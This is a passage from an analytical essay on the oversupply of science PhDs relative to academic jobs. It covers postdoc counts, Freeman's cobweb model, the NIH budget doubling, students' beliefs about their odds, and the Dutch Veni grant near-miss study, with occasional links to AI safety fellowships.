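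|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 256 | 350 | 260 | 675 |
| Computer and information sciences | 206 | 391 | 378 | 1,372 |

The number of new mathematics PhDs going straight into academic jobs hardly changed, and in computer science it rose by more than 80%. The shares taking academic jobs fell because other employers hired far more people. NCSES counts any post at a college, medical school or university research institute as academic, so the figures include jobs off the tenure track. NCSES found that among people with science, engineering or health doctorates who worked at US universities and four-year colleges in 2019, 46.6% had tenure, 14.8% were on the tenure track, and almost 39% held other positions.

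In 2024, the share of new PhD graduates with a definite job or postdoc fell in every broad field of science and engineering, including by 5 percentage points in biology and 6 in mathematics and the physical sciences. Biology had the lowest share, at 63%. Postdocs became more common in most fields, while industry's share of non-postdoc jobs had been falling since at least 2022. One explanation is that companies were hiring fewer people and some graduates took postdocs instead, but the figures don't measure what graduates would have preferred.

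Postdoc numbers fell during the pandemic, from 66,247 in 2019 to 62,750 in 2022. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* shows that they then rose by more than 7,000 in two years, to a record of almost 70,000. People on temporary visas held 58.3% of postdoc positions in 2024. The number of postdocs who were US citizens or permanent residents fell by 2.5% between 2020 and 2024, so visa holders account for all of the growth over that period.

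Small changes in these numbers may not be meaningful, because postdocs are hard to count. *Shaping the Future of Research* describes an earlier period when the National Research Council put the total at just over 50,000, the National Institutes of Health thought such a count might be too low by a factor of two, and the member institutions of the National Postdoctoral Association alone reported about 79,000.

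In the fall of 2024, about 51,000 people began full-time doctoral programs in science, engineering and health, up from about 47,000 in 2021. If they take six years, most will graduate around 2030. In 2025 the federal government canceled many research grants and a number of universities admitted fewer PhD students, but the latest NCSES counts predate both changes. For people already in training, the timing of the cuts matters more than their size, because a faculty hiring freeze removes openings at once, while admitting fewer students reduces the number of graduates only about six years later. In the example department, a two-year hiring freeze would remove two openings while 16 people graduated. Cuts to research grants could also quickly reduce the number of postdocs, since federal money is the main support for nearly half of them.

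### Germany and Canada

German universities employ many temporary researchers for each professor. *There are alternatives* models a typical institute with six professors and 52 employees in total. Of these employees, 55% have no doctorate and 72% have fixed-term contracts, which leaves about 15 permanent jobs, including the professorships. The average fixed-term contract lasts 20 months, so someone employed this way for six years will have had about four. In engineering, 82% of staff have fixed-term contracts.

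These figures allow a rough estimate of R0. If the 29 or so people without doctorates are all working toward one and finish in six years, the institute graduates almost five PhDs a year. Six professors with 20-year careers create one opening about every three years. R0 is then about 16, twice the figure for American engineering. This is an upper estimate, because some people don't finish and some of the 29 may not be seeking a doctorate.

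Reithmeier, O'Leary and colleagues (2019, *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto*) searched the internet for all 10,886 people who earned PhDs there between 2000 and 2015. In 2016, 26% were tenure-track professors, and just over half worked somewhere in higher education. The share who eventually become professors could be higher, since the most recent graduates had only had a year to find a post. It could also fall for later graduates, because the number of PhDs awarded each year nearly doubled over the period. Toronto is a leading research university, so its graduates may do better than those of other Canadian universities.

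### How long scientists keep publishing

Publication records show how long people stay in research, whatever post they hold. In *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh followed authors in three fields over half a century. According to Chemistry World's *A career in research is becoming increasingly ‘temporary’*, the fields were astronomy, ecology and robotics, and the data came from each field's principal journals. The time it took for half of a cohort to leave fell from 35 years for scientists who started in the 1960s to five years for those who started in the 2010s. The share who spent their whole career as supporting authors, never leading a paper, rose from 25% to 60%.

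Boothby and colleagues studied all fields in the United States, using the records of 3.5 million researchers. They treated a person's first paper as the start of a career and the last as its end. Between 1990 and 2010, an average of 11% of researchers left each year, and 1.26 people entered for each one who left. The two numbers together give the growth of the workforce:

growth rate = turnover × (replacement rate − 1)

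In a workforce of 1,000, about 110 people leave in a year and 139 enter, so it grows by 29 people, or 2.9%. Fields reach similar growth rates in different ways. Chemistry had a turnover of 13% and a replacement rate of 1.18, which gives growth of about 2% a year. Earth and space science had a turnover of 7% and a replacement rate of 1.48, which gives growth of about 3%, but people in that field stay much longer.

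A replacement rate of 1.26 does not mean that most entrants can have a long career, even though it sounds far less alarming than an R0 of 8. Most people who leave do so early in their careers, so they mainly vacate student and postdoc positions. In Boothby and colleagues' data, half of active researchers had published their first paper within about the previous five years, and about 35% had been publishing for ten years or more.

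These proportions changed little between 1990 and 2010, which seems to conflict with the steep decline that Milojević and colleagues found. This may be partly because their comparison starts in the 1960s, so much of the decline could have happened before 1990. They also studied only three fields. In Boothby and colleagues' broader data, departures among early-career researchers peaked in 1997 and then fell slightly.

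Changes in who becomes an author can also make careers look shorter. A student who helped with an experiment and then left might never have appeared on a paper in 1965, but today may be named as an author and counted as having a very short career. *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* found that the share of PhD recipients who published had risen in genetics, stayed about the same in chemistry and fallen in astrophysics, economics and psychology. This bias therefore probably varies by field.

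Boothby and colleagues excluded everyone with a single paper because the software that matches names to people sometimes splits one author into several. This also removed many people who really did leave after one paper, so true turnover is probably higher than their estimate. But some people continue doing research after their last paper. Chemistry has close ties to industry, and a chemist who joins a company laboratory and stops publishing looks the same in the publication data as one who has left science.

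## Why the oversupply persists: funding booms and trainee labor

PhD graduates in science have outnumbered permanent academic posts for decades, even though a shortage of jobs normally deters newcomers. Economists first attributed the oversupply to a delay in newcomers' response to the shortage, and later to how governments pay for research.

### The market that should correct itself

Freeman (1975), in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market*, described a market for physicists that corrects itself late, because students choose a field based on current salaries but reach the job market only when they finish training. Economists call this a cobweb model because a graph of salaries against the number of graduates forms a cobweb shape around the balance point. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied the model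 to engineering.

Suppose that training takes six years and that the market is in balance when 1,000 people graduate each year. Every 100 extra graduates lower the starting salary by $4,000, and every $1,000 off the salary deters 20 students. If 1,200 people graduate this year, the salary falls by $8,000 and 160 fewer students than usual enter. Six years later only 840 people graduate, the salary rises to $6,400 above normal, and 128 extra students enter. In general,

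next imbalance = −(fall in salary per extra graduate × students deterred per dollar) × current imbalance

In this example the product in brackets is 0.8, so each swing is 80% as large as the one before and the market slowly settles. If every $1,000 deterred 30 students, the product would be 1.2 and the swings would grow.

Physics had a boom and then a bust. Alpher, Fiske and Porter (1980), in *Physics manpower*, recalled a generation of physicists whose greatest problem was choosing among attractive offers. Government funding tightened in the late 1960s. Grodzins, in *Where Have All the Physicists Gone?*, found that about as many PhDs worked in physics in 1973 as in 1968, although universities had produced five more classes of graduates.

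Some surplus PhDs waited in postdocs instead of leaving the field. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) cites a 1981 National Research Council report in which almost 40% of 1972 physics and chemistry PhDs said they had extended their postdocs because they lacked other jobs. This weakens the correction that the cobweb model predicts. A physicist in a third postdoc doesn't raise the unemployment rate or push down professors' salaries, so a student who looks at either figure will underestimate the surplus.

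### How research grants create trainees

In the cobweb model, the number of students depends on what they can expect to earn after graduating. Boothby and colleagues pointed out that in a laboratory science, the number also depends on how much work professors need done now. Universities and funders count much of this work as training, and economists call it trainee labor when PhD students and postdocs do it.

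*Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known account of this oversupply, written by four biologists, including a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It argues that biomedical research is in "perpetual disequilibrium". Professors spend much of their grant money on students and postdocs, who do most of the research. Some of these trainees later start their own laboratories, which need trainees too, so the number of scientists keeps growing unless budgets limit it.

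Trainees earn less than permanent staff, but they take time to become useful. Suppose a postdoc costs $60,000 a year and a staff scientist (a permanent researcher who does not lead a laboratory) costs $100,000. If the postdoc needs a year to learn the work, a two-year postdoc costs $120,000 per productive year, more than the staff scientist. A four-year postdoc costs $80,000, which is less. Low pay gives a professor a reason to hire trainees and to keep them for a long time.

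A professor who replaced trainees with permanent staff out of concern for graduates' prospects would have fewer people than rival laboratories and might lose the next grant. The professor loses nothing if trainees later fail to find posts. The university also has little reason to object to hiring trainees. The economist Paula Stephan, quoted in Pacific Standard's *It’s a Great Time for the Life Sciences*, compares American universities to high-end shopping malls. They build good facilities and in effect rent them to professors, who pay from their grants and staff their laboratories with people they can easily let go in bad times.

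Alberts and colleagues blame federal rules for part of this expansion. On top of a project's direct costs, the government pays universities "indirect costs" for buildings and administration. It makes these payments on professors' salaries too, and universities can count the interest on new buildings. A university can therefore hire professors whose salaries come from grants and recover much of the cost of the buildings they work in. Daniels, then president of Johns Hopkins University, a large recipient of NIH money, disagrees. He argues in *A generation at risk* that grants do not cover the full cost of research. The universities' own share of spending on academic research rose from 8.7% in 1962 to 19.4% in 2012. Both could be right, since a university may lose money on research overall and still gain money by hiring one more grant-funded professor.

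Recruitment from abroad was already keeping up the supply of bioscience PhDs in the 1990s despite poor job prospects. Alberts and colleagues also point to the appeal of the research itself, which leads many people to accept the odds. The way students are funded matters too. Over several decades, the number of biomedical students on training grants and individual fellowships stayed constant, while the number paid from research grants grew. An agency decides how many fellowships to offer, but the number of students on research grants depends on thousands of separate hiring decisions. This mechanism requires senior researchers who depend on junior labor, and mentors in AI safety may not.

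Nationally, the number of postdocs roughly quadrupled between 1979 and 2019, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom, while the number of graduate students about doubled. Full-time science and engineering faculty grew by 88% over a similar period. The early surveys missed some postdocs, so the true increase in postdocs was probably smaller, but only a very large undercount could explain the whole difference in growth rates.

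### The shortage that never came

Students in the cobweb model mistakenly assume that today's salaries will last, so good forecasts could in principle steady the market. But in the 1980s, analysts at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research outside medicine, wrongly predicted a cumulative shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers by about 2010.

One of the analysts explained the method in The Scientist's *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. The team multiplied the falling number of college-age Americans by the share who earned bachelor's degrees in natural science or engineering, which had been stable for thirty years. This forecasts the number of degrees but does not measure how many scientists employers will want, and it leaves out the response at the center of Freeman's model. If the college-age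 population falls by 20% and the share studying science rises from 5% to 6.25%, the number of degrees does not change.

Other bodies repeated the forecast, with shortfalls ranging from 560,000 to 675,000 and dates from 2000 to 2010. Mervis reported in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that by 1991 a congressional committee was investigating whether political considerations had influenced the NSF's figure. *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* (Marr, 2010) compiles the record of the hearing that followed on April 8, 1992. According to West (1994), the expert witnesses called the study "seriously flawed" and said that the shortage, which was supposed to begin in the late 1980s, had never appeared. Many fields had a surplus instead.

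A predicted shortage of scientists is a good argument for a larger science budget, and advocates had made similar arguments before. In *Why There Is a Job Shortage*, Gruner wrote in 1970 that advocates of research spending had often justified it by the need to train graduate students, whether or not anyone urgently needed the results. He added that everyone had believed the demand for PhD scientists was inexhaustible. This doesn't prove that the NSF's analysts were insincere. But an agency gains support when it overestimates demand, and students who believe the estimate don't discover the error until they have spent six years in training.

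### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the NIH budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an unusually large increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Spending then stagnated, and by 2007 it was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for general inflation. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008).

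They compared the episode to what economists call the accelerator, in which companies buy many machines while demand is growing and few once it levels off. Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and employment rises with the budget by 10% a year for five years. In the fifth year the field hires about 220 people, 146 for new posts and 73 as replacements. If the budget then stays flat, the field hires only about 80 people the next year. A 5% budget cut would end hiring. Meanwhile, the students and postdocs laboratories recruited during the boom are still finishing their training.

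Alberts and colleagues attribute the latest part of the rapid growth in biomedical PhDs and postdocs to the doubling. The number of postdocs increased most among people born abroad. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared biomedical postdocs before and after the government decided to raise spending, and found that postdoc appointments became longer. *The writing on the wall* (Bourne, 2013) described the result as a "holding tank" of talented people with few openings ahead of them.

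Applicants' chances of getting a grant held steady at about 25% during the boom because the NIH made more awards as more proposals came in. Between 2003 and 2006 it cut the number of new awards by 20%, but scientists submitted even more proposals. A professor whose laboratory will close without a grant has good reason to apply again, although a smaller prize fund reduces effort in the simplest contest models. The R01 is the NIH's main grant for an individual scientist's project. Daniels reports that the success rate for R01s and equivalent grants fell from 30% in 2003 to 17% about a decade later. At those rates, the average number of applications needed to get a grant rose from about three to about six.

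The average age at which scientists got their first R01 also rose, from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists in their mid-thirties or younger received an estimated 16% to 22% of grants in the early 1980s, but later only 3%. Most of this change began well before the NIH budget doubled, so the extra money did not cause it, but it did not reverse it either.

Daniels considers whether reviewers favor established scientists, but the gap in success rates is too small to explain most of the delay in getting a first R01. Applicants aged 45 or younger did worse than older ones in 20 of 21 years, but never by more than three percentage points. For physicians, the age at first R01 rose by about 7.5 years after 1980, and the age at first medical school appointment rose by four to five, so more than half of the extra wait came before they had a faculty job. Some of the extra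 wait may have been useful, since scientists today have more to learn, but Daniels doubts that this justifies the delay.

The doubling was one event in one country, and nobody can observe the same researchers under slower growth. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that a gradual increase would have produced more science for the money, and note that American biomedical publications did not speed up after 1999, but they accept that this is hard to establish. Comparing biomedicine with other American fields helps only in part, because the fields share some of the same students and foreign postdocs. Postdoc numbers can also grow without a boom. In engineering, which had no such doubling, they rose more than 2.5-fold after 2000, compared with about 30% in the biomedical and health sciences. Ginther and Rosenbloom found that the link between biomedical funding and postdoc numbers no longer held after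 2010. The doubling is better evidence about who is harmed when growth stops than about why academic science came to rely on trainees.

### Larger teams

The doubling may also have hurt young scientists by enlarging research teams. When ten people sign a paper, a hiring committee has trouble telling which of the junior authors had the ideas, so it may prefer candidates who are already well known. *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science* (Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2024) tested this idea. The study followed people who earned US doctorates between 1969 and 2004, using surveys that ran until 2013, and matched each person to the average number of authors per paper in their field when they graduated. That average rose from 1.8 to 3.6 over the period.

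The study measures team size by the number of authors per paper in a field, not by the size of each person's own team. A scientist with many collaborators publishes more and may beat rivals who have few, but nobody gains an advantage if everyone's team grows. Among graduates who started out in academia, one more author per paper in the field was associated with a 25% lower chance of a tenure-track post, a 28% lower chance of tenure and an 11% lower chance of federal funding. The effect on tenure-track posts was about five percentage points larger for women and for people born abroad.

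The end of mandatory retirement does not explain this pattern, which was stronger among people who graduated before that change. The doubling of the NIH budget seems to have contributed to team growth. Three years after the budget began to rise, teams in basic biomedical fields had grown by about 0.55 authors more than teams in other sciences.

Andalón and colleagues probably overstate the case when they conclude that larger teams can account for the entire decline in tenure prospects. If each additional author cuts the chance of tenure by 28%, an increase of 1.8 authors cuts it by about 45%. The share of early-career researchers with tenure fell by about 27%, from 37% in 1997 to 27% in 2013. The periods differ, but an effect this large would leave almost nothing for other causes to explain. Team size may partly be a proxy for the number of trainees. A field whose professors take on more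 trainees will have longer author lists and also more candidates for each post, and the study's main controls cover only seven broad groups of fields. Crowding would produce the same correlation as hiring committees' uncertainty.

### The case for trainee-staffed research

Alberts and colleagues concede that the system has "undoubtedly produced great science", and they count this among the reasons reform has been slow. Ginther and Rosenbloom found that universities' research output rose with their number of postdocs across a range of disciplines. They warn that cuts to federal funding and limits on immigration could therefore reduce future research.

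Society may also gain from having more scientists than a private market would employ. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) explain that private companies invest too little in research because the benefits of a discovery spread far beyond whoever paid for it. They consider this the best argument for public spending on basic science, but a weaker one for any single country than it used to be, because knowledge and scientists now cross borders more easily.

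This is an argument for more research, which permanent employees could also do. At the salaries in the earlier example, $600,000 pays for ten postdocs or six staff scientists. The choice depends on whether six experienced people can do as much as ten who are still partly learning. The correlation between postdocs and output doesn't settle that, because universities with more postdocs may also have better equipment and stronger professors. Alberts and colleagues would accept smaller laboratories and more expensive research in return for better careers and more time to think. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* reports that about 30 scientific leaders later examined their proposals. The leaders agreed about the problems but not the solutions, and the proposal to admit fewer PhD students was especially controversial.

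## Why people enter with poor odds: surveys and experiments

There are four main explanations for why so many people accept PhD and postdoc places despite poor odds of becoming professors. They may overestimate how many graduates become professors. They may know the odds but think themselves better than their rivals. They may enjoy research enough to accept the odds. Or they may never really decide, because a PhD or a postdoc is what people around them do next. More than one explanation can apply to the same person, but they call for different remedies. Publishing placement records, for example, could help someone who misjudges the odds but not someone who knows them and wants to do research anyway.

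### What students believe about the odds

In the fall of 2017, Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj emailed a survey to 9,141 PhD students at 54 leading US chemistry departments (56 in the published version, *Chasing the academic dream*, 2022), and 1,330 replied (*Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers*, 2021). On average, the students thought that 24.5% of the PhD students in their program would become tenure-track professors at research-intensive US universities. The true share was about 5%, and no department's was above 10%. Fewer than 30% of the students answered 10% or less, and 45% answered above 20%.

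They were even further off about publishing. Together they expected to produce 310 first-author papers in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* before graduating. Only about one chemistry student in 200 manages this, so six or seven papers would have been realistic.

The 5% figure is probably a little low, but hardly by enough to explain a fivefold gap. It comes partly from matching the names of 2008–2010 graduates to a 2015 list of chemistry faculty, which would miss chemists hired by other departments or after 2015.

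Other surveys give very different results. Sauermann and Roach (2016), in *Why pursue the postdoc path?*, asked postdocs what share of life science PhDs hold a tenure-track post five years after graduating. Their average answer was 14.75%, close to the federal figure of 14.3% published in 2012. By 2016 the official figure had fallen to 10.6%, so the postdocs' estimate was slightly out of date but not badly wrong. But Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, found that students who began a PhD interested in academic research put the chance that a graduate in their field "can find" a research faculty job at 49%.

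The wording explains some of the difference. A student may believe both that 15% of graduates become professors and that half of all graduates could if they tried, because many prefer other work. Experience probably matters too. In the chemistry survey, first-year students' estimates for their program were about 7 percentage points higher than those of students in their fourth year or later. When Roach and Sauermann surveyed the same students again after three years, the average estimate had fallen from 49% to around 30%. People therefore seem to misjudge the odds most when they start a PhD and to know them much better by the time they take a postdoc.

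Departments don't make the odds easy to find. Ganguli and colleagues looked for placement records on the websites of 56 chemistry departments and found none for 70% of them. Freeman's group had a similar experience when it asked biology departments for such data.

### An experiment with placement records

If students take postdocs because they overestimate their chances, accurate information should persuade some of them not to. Ganguli and colleagues tested this by sorting the departments into groups of three with similar rankings. They emailed respondents at one randomly chosen department in each group a link to a website that listed past placement rates for every department. Respondents at another department received nothing, and the researchers used the third for a pilot of a different study.

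A year later, they compared the answers of the 316 students who had completed both surveys. Students who had received the link lowered their estimates of their own chances by 3.8 percentage points more than the control group, after adjustment for their characteristics and initial beliefs, but their estimates for other students in their program did not change measurably more than the control group's. The drop in estimates of their own chances was largest among those who had been most optimistic. This pattern is puzzling because the website gave odds only for the program as a whole. The researchers had expected the information to have, if anything, a weaker effect on students' beliefs about themselves than on their beliefs about others.

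The information had no detectable effect on careers. The researchers looked up 455 respondents who had expected to graduate by 2020 and found that about a third had started a postdoc. Those who had received the link were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have started one, with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This is only weak evidence that information makes no difference. In the first survey, students whose estimate for their program was 10 points higher rated their own likelihood of taking a postdoc about 2 points higher. If beliefs about one's own chances matter about as much, a drop of 3.8 points would reduce the share taking a postdoc by less than one point. The experiment was far too small to detect such a change, though its results make a reduction of more than about 7 points unlikely. The treatment was also mild, and the researchers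 could confirm only that at least 35% of those who received the link visited the website.

Students who received the link also rated faculty jobs about 0.3 points more attractive than the control group did, on a five-point scale. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that learning how hard these jobs are to get may have made them more appealing. But the average rating fell by 0.29 points between the surveys, so the students who received the link probably lost less interest than the control group did.

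The researchers offer several reasons why plans might not change. Students may enjoy a postdoc, need one for a visa, or expect it to help them get a job in industry. They have also spent years on their training, which makes switching harder. According to UMass Amherst, the researchers thought personal testimonials might have had more effect than abstract numbers. Someone applying for a three-month AI safety fellowship has usually put much less time into the field than a fourth-year chemist, so accurate odds might change more decisions there, though the chemistry experiment can't show whether they would.

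### Confidence in one's own skill

A person who knows that only one in ten succeeds may still enter if she believes she is in the top tenth. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) cites psychologists' findings that the vast majority of people rate themselves above average on almost any positive trait, and reports an experiment designed to test whether this leads too many people to enter a competition.

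In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, participants decided, without communicating, whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants made money. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and a test of skill or knowledge determined it in others. If the top two entrants share $50 and every other entrant loses $10, for example, seven entrants break even as a group and eight lose money. Someone who expects an average rank should therefore stay out if many others are likely to enter. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it depended on chance, so ignorance of the number of places or a taste for gambling cannot fully explain why they entered.

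Excess entry was greatest when the experimenters had told volunteers in advance that skill would affect their earnings. This attracted people who thought they were good at the test, but they did not fully consider that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake "reference group neglect". New PhD students could easily make the same mistake, since many were among the best in their college classes and now compete with others who were too.

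Grieco and Hogarth argue instead that excess entry happens because people like uncertain gambles when the uncertainty is about something they feel competent at. They report an experiment in which overconfidence itself played no role. If they are right, people might still enter in large numbers after learning exactly how good they are.

Surveys of scientists give only partial support for overconfidence. The chemistry students put their own chance of a professorship at 24%, slightly below the 24.5% they gave for their program. But a student who plans to work in industry may put her own chance near zero, so the average could include much higher estimates from students who want to be professors. Sauermann and Roach avoided this problem by asking only postdocs who hoped for faculty posts. They found signs of overconfidence in the life sciences but not in chemistry or physics.

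In Roach and Sauermann's panel, students rated their research ability relative to others in their specialty from 0 to 10, where 5 was average. The mean was 6.17 early in the PhD and 6.64 three years later. The students were all at leading research universities, so some of this confidence may have been justified.

### The price of doing science

If scientists enjoy research for its own sake, they should accept lower pay for jobs that let them do it freely. This tradeoff is hard to see in ordinary salary data because the most able scientists may get both more money and more freedom.

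Suppose every employer pays $10,000 less for a job in which scientists can publish. A typical biologist gets one offer of $80,000 with publishing and two of $90,000 without. A star gets two offers of $110,000 with publishing and one of $120,000 without. Both kinds of job average $100,000, so publishing seems to have no effect on pay. The $10,000 difference appears only when one compares offers made to the same person.

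In 2004 the economist Scott Stern made this comparison with data on postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. He found that more science-oriented employers offered lower pay, even when he left out academic jobs. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same scientist, as the example suggests.

Stern's method measures an average price among people with several offers, who may be unusually strong candidates. The employers may also have differed in other ways that affect pay. Later researchers instead asked scientists how much extra pay they would need to give up publishing. This approach holds the rest of the job constant and shows how much individuals differ, but respondents lose no money by giving a high answer. The later studies therefore complement Stern's more than they replicate it.

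Enjoyment of research also helps explain who stays interested. Roach and Sauermann followed 854 science and engineering students at 39 US universities from 2010, when they were in their first or second year, to 2013. They asked how attractive each student found a research faculty career, "putting job availability aside". At the start, 80% found it attractive. Three years later, 55% of all the students still did, 25% had lost interest, 5% had gained it, and 15% had not been interested at either time.

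| | Stayed interested, 2010 | Stayed interested, 2013 | Lost interest, 2010 | Lost interest, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that a graduate can find a faculty job | 49% | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| Strong interest in basic research | 92% | 92% | 87% | 53% |
| Considers freedom to choose projects important | 92% | 88% | 86% | 61% |
| Considers salary important | 79% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Self-rated ability (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

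Students who lost interest in academic careers and those who stayed interested became more pessimistic about jobs by similar amounts, but only those who lost interest came to care much less about basic research and freedom. Roach and Sauermann conclude that students' changing tastes and their views of their own ability explain the loss of interest better than the job market does.

However, Roach and Sauermann told students to ignore the job market when answering. The answers can show that poor prospects did not make students dislike the work, but not whether poor prospects led them to give up a career they would have liked. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as Roach and Sauermann acknowledge, because a student who has decided to join a company may then lose interest in basic research.

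### The postdoc as a default

Sauermann and Roach's 2016 article draws on a larger group of 5,928 PhD students from the same universities. In 2010, 79% of those in the life sciences and 53% of those in other fields planned to take a postdoc. More than a third of the students planning a postdoc did not rate a research professorship as their most attractive career. Only 62% of life science students had thought about their careers to a large extent, and those who had were less likely to plan a postdoc. This suggests that some students treat the postdoc as the normal next step until they consider what it is for.

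Many students had a reason to plan a postdoc. In the life sciences, 78% believed that even a research job in industry required at least a year of postdoctoral work. The number of postdoctoral years students thought their preferred job required strongly predicted whether they planned a postdoc, but the number of jobs they thought were available did not. If students respond to a shortage of jobs by training longer to become more competitive, the number of people in training can rise for a time, instead of falling as in Freeman's cobweb model.

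By 2013, 74% of the life science graduates and 46% of the others had taken a postdoc. Sauermann and Roach asked 1,006 postdocs why. The most common reason was to improve their chances of getting the job they wanted, but those who had not been planning a postdoc in 2010 most often said they had trouble finding another job. Extra federal research money in 2009 probably made postdoc positions unusually easy to get in these years.

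The postdocs also knew much less about other careers than about academic ones. Only 4% of those in the life sciences felt a severe lack of information about academic research careers, compared with 34% for research in established companies and 44% for work outside research. Most of them would learn nothing new from warnings about the academic job market. But without good information about other jobs, they could not judge their alternatives.

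Advisors may reinforce the default. In *Science PhD Career Preferences*, Sauermann and Roach (2012) surveyed 4,109 students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics. Students reported that their laboratories and departments encouraged research professorships far more strongly than any other career, even in chemistry, where more students favored research in established companies. A later survey, *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics*, found that 33.8% of PhD students ranked research careers highest for themselves, while 78.9% thought their advisor would rank such careers highest for them. Both surveys measured what students believed their advisors wanted, and some students may have been mistaken.

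### What stated preferences cannot show

People do not always remember accurately what they used to want. The 1,479 neuroscientists in *Factors That Influence Career Choice among Different Populations of Neuroscience Trainees* recalled that their interest in research professorships had declined since they began their PhDs. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, people who had left academic research recalled that by the end of the PhD they had been most interested in the kind of job they now held. They could have gone into the work they wanted, or their current jobs could have changed what they remember wanting.

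Roach and Sauermann reduced this problem by surveying the same students twice, but they could include only people who were still doing a PhD three years later. This excluded students who had quit, who may have been the most discouraged. All of these surveys also leave out people who considered a PhD and decided against it. They can show what entrants believe and want, but not how many others stayed away because they knew the odds.

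To separate the explanations in AI safety, a survey would have to reach people before they apply for a fellowship. It could ask them what share of fellows later get research jobs, what they think their own chances are, and what they would do instead. Comparing the answers with actual outcomes would show whether they misjudge the odds for fellows in general or only their own. An experiment like the one with the chemistry students could then test whether the mistake affects their decisions.

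## Natural experiments on early success and later careers

Scientists who win grants and prizes early in their careers tend to win more of them later. This could be a Matthew effect, in which early success itself leads to later success, or the same able people could keep winning. An early rejection damages a career if the first explanation is right, but mostly reflects the applicant's ability if the second is.

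### Merton's laureates

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Many of the laureates said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. This happened mainly when people of unequal reputation wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. One physicist said that early in his career, famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out, and that later he suspected he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

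Merton called this testimony "presumptive evidence", since the laureates benefited from the effect and had no reason to complain of it. One laureate also said the effect could hurt a junior scientist who had published only with famous colleagues, because an employer would wonder how much of the work was the junior scientist's own. Andalón and colleagues later used the same argument to explain why larger teams might harm young scientists. But Merton thought the effect was also useful, because a famous name could get a good paper noticed at a time when a chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals.

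The interviews can't show how much recognition changes a career, but Merton described a situation, which he called the 41st chair, that later researchers could use to measure it. Any award with a fixed number of places will exclude some people as good as the winners. The French Academy, for example, has only 40 seats, and it left out Descartes, Molière and Proust.

### How a near-miss comparison works

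Suppose half of the applicants for a grant are strong and win any competition 60% of the time, the other half win 20% of the time, and winning once has no effect on later chances. Three-quarters of the first round's winners are strong, compared with one-third of its losers. In the second round, 50% of the earlier winners succeed, but only 33% of the earlier losers do. This gap comes entirely from the difference in applicants' strength, even though it looks like a Matthew effect.

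A near-miss comparison avoids this problem by including only applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Many funders rank proposals and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are usually about equally good, and a different panel might well have ranked them the other way round. If the narrow winners later do much better than the narrow losers, the grant is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

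Researchers can check whether the two groups were alike by comparing their records from before the decision. They can also look for similar gaps between neighboring ranks where there was no cutoff, since a gap there would suggest that the ranking itself predicts success. The method measures only what a grant does for people near the cutoff, and a grant might do more or less for someone ranked far below it.

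### Dutch early-career grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the Veni itself. There was no such difference between neighboring ranks away from the cutoff.

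The next step for these applicants was the Vidi, a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. The success rates in the third row of the table can be calculated from the two rows above.

| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won it | 26% | 10% |
| Success rate of those who applied | 44% | 25% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

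Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often for the mid-career grant. Had they applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won it, closing 5 of the 16 percentage points. If the additional applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, they would have closed about 8 points. The difference in applications accounts for roughly 30% to 50% of the gap, if the people who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did. The true share may be lower, since people with weak projects were probably less likely to apply. Bol and colleagues describe the share only as a "substantial portion". They found that the losers had not left academia or the country more often than the winners, but had chosen not to apply.

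The rest of the gap comes from the winners' higher success rate when they did apply. Their publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff, so better published work does not explain their higher success rate. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, although Bol and colleagues acknowledge that the money could also have given winners time to write a better second proposal.

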